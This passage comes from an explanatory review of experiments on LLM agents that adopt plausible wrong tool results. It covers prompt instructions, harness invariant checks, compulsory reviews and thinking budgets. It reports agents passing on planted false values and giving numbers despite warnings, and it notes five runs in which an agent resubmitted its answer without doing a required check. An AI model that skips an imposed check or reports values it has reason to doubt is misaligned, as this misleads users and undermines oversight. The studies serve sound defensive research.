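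Yang and colleagues tried more specific instructions on six models. In COMPARE, they told the agent to check the tool's result against its prior knowledge, the task's constraints and, in arithmetic, any result it could derive independently. In VERIFY, they told it to respond to a conflict with one substantially different check instead of repeating the same query or code. DISCLOSE, the request to report conflicts to the user, lowered average adoption only slightly and reduced accuracy by up to 1.7 points. The table gives average accuracy when the tool worked, followed by average adoption when it returned plausible wrong content, in percent.

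| Tool | No added instruction | COMPARE | VERIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 94.2 / 75.4 | 90.9 / 67.6 | 94.2 / 70.0 |
| Document summaries | 68.1 / 39.0 | 63.7 / 29.3 | 69.9 / 35.2 |
| Code executor | 99.8 / 40.2 | 100.0 / 31.2 | 99.9 / 30.4 |

COMPARE lowered adoption of false claims most in search and summaries, but it also made the agents less accurate when the tool was right. With summaries of novels, adoption fell from 33.0% to 11.4%, while accuracy with correct summaries fell from 60.0% to 49.5%. VERIFY lowered adoption less there but barely reduced accuracy when the tool was right, so Yang and colleagues recommend starting with it.

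The search figures somewhat overstate COMPARE's effect, because the instruction changed which questions led the agent to the planted answer. On questions that count under both prompts, adoption fell by 5.3 points rather than 7.8. For GPT-5.4-mini, the drop shrinks from 15.9 points to 3.1, which could be due to chance.

In arithmetic, the gains came without any loss of accuracy, but they depended on the operation. VERIFY cut the adoption of wrong sums from 21.6% to 8.0%, but that of wrong powers only from 44.7% to 41.3%. An instruction to check can't help much when the model can't do the calculation. Even for sums, the instruction didn't eliminate the errors.

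### Agents that report a number after a warning

Some agents report a suspect value even when software has checked it for them. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked agents how many records in a catalogue matched two or three conditions. In the faulty runs, the catalogue returned a wrong count, for instance by ignoring one of the conditions, and repeating the query produced the same count.

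Seven open-weight models gave a wrong answer in 74.0% of these runs. The rate was 72.3% with a checklist in the prompt and 73.8% when a second copy of the model reviewed each call before it ran.

Nothing in a single response reveals such a fault, but further queries can. Suppose an agent asks for blood samples from women, and the catalogue ignores the second condition and returns the total for all blood samples, 120. A query for blood samples that are not from women also returns 120. The two counts should add up to the total, but they add up to 240. In general, for conditions A and B,

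N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A),

where N is the count that the catalogue returns. The agents worked from a command line and could have sent these queries themselves. Dip and colleagues instead had the software run the test after each filtered count, and compared ways of acting on a failure:

| What happened when a count failed the test | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The agent received a warning | 70.1% |
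| The agent received a warning and had permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| The software withheld the count | 1.7% |

With the warning, the agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. But the agents still gave a number, apparently because they thought the task required one. When they were allowed to abstain, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59%, depending on the model. With the same permission but without the test's results, 73.3% of answers were wrong.

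Withholding the count prevented wrong answers mostly by making the agent abstain, so the user usually didn't get the right count either. The software also can't catch a fault that leaves the two sides of the equation equal.

In their search experiment, Yang and colleagues labelled every search result as having low reliability and told the agents to consider the label. This weaker warning reduced average adoption of the planted answers only from 75.4% to 70.3%.

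### Reviews, instructions and thinking budgets

A general instruction to check leaves the agent to decide whether to do it. In the middle of a task, the agent has to apply the instruction to a particular result and find something to compare it with, and nothing happens if it doesn't. A compulsory review depends less on the agent's initiative, because code outside the model holds back the answer and starts another turn. By then the agent has a complete solution and no next step to plan. It can still skip the check, and in five of the 55 runs with a compulsory review, it resubmitted its answer without checking.

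A larger thinking budget lets the model reason for longer but doesn't ensure that it checks the tool's output. The model can spend the extra tokens planning its next step or explaining why the tool's value makes sense. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, which could solve nearly all the arithmetic problems themselves, ran at medium reasoning effort with and without the added instructions. COMPARE cut mini's adoption of wrong code results from 48.8% to 23.7%, and VERIFY cut nano's from 60.4% to 31.3%. The models evidently had the ability and the room to check the tool's output, but often didn't do so until the prompt told them to. The instructions may also have made them think for longer, but Yang and colleagues don't report whether they did.

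Results for Qwen3-30B allow a rough comparison between adding an instruction and using extended thinking. Without thinking, the model adopted 52.2% of the wrong code results. COMPARE lowered that to 42.7% and VERIFY to 43.0%, while the thinking version, with no added instruction, adopted 39.4%. Adding a sentence to the prompt therefore lowered the rate by about three-quarters as much as thinking did. DISCLOSE lowered it almost as much, to 43.3%, so for this model any mention of conflicting evidence may have been enough. Yang and colleagues did not give these instructions to the thinking version, and Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi did not vary the thinking budget, so it is unknown whether a model that already thinks at length would gain as much from being made to check.
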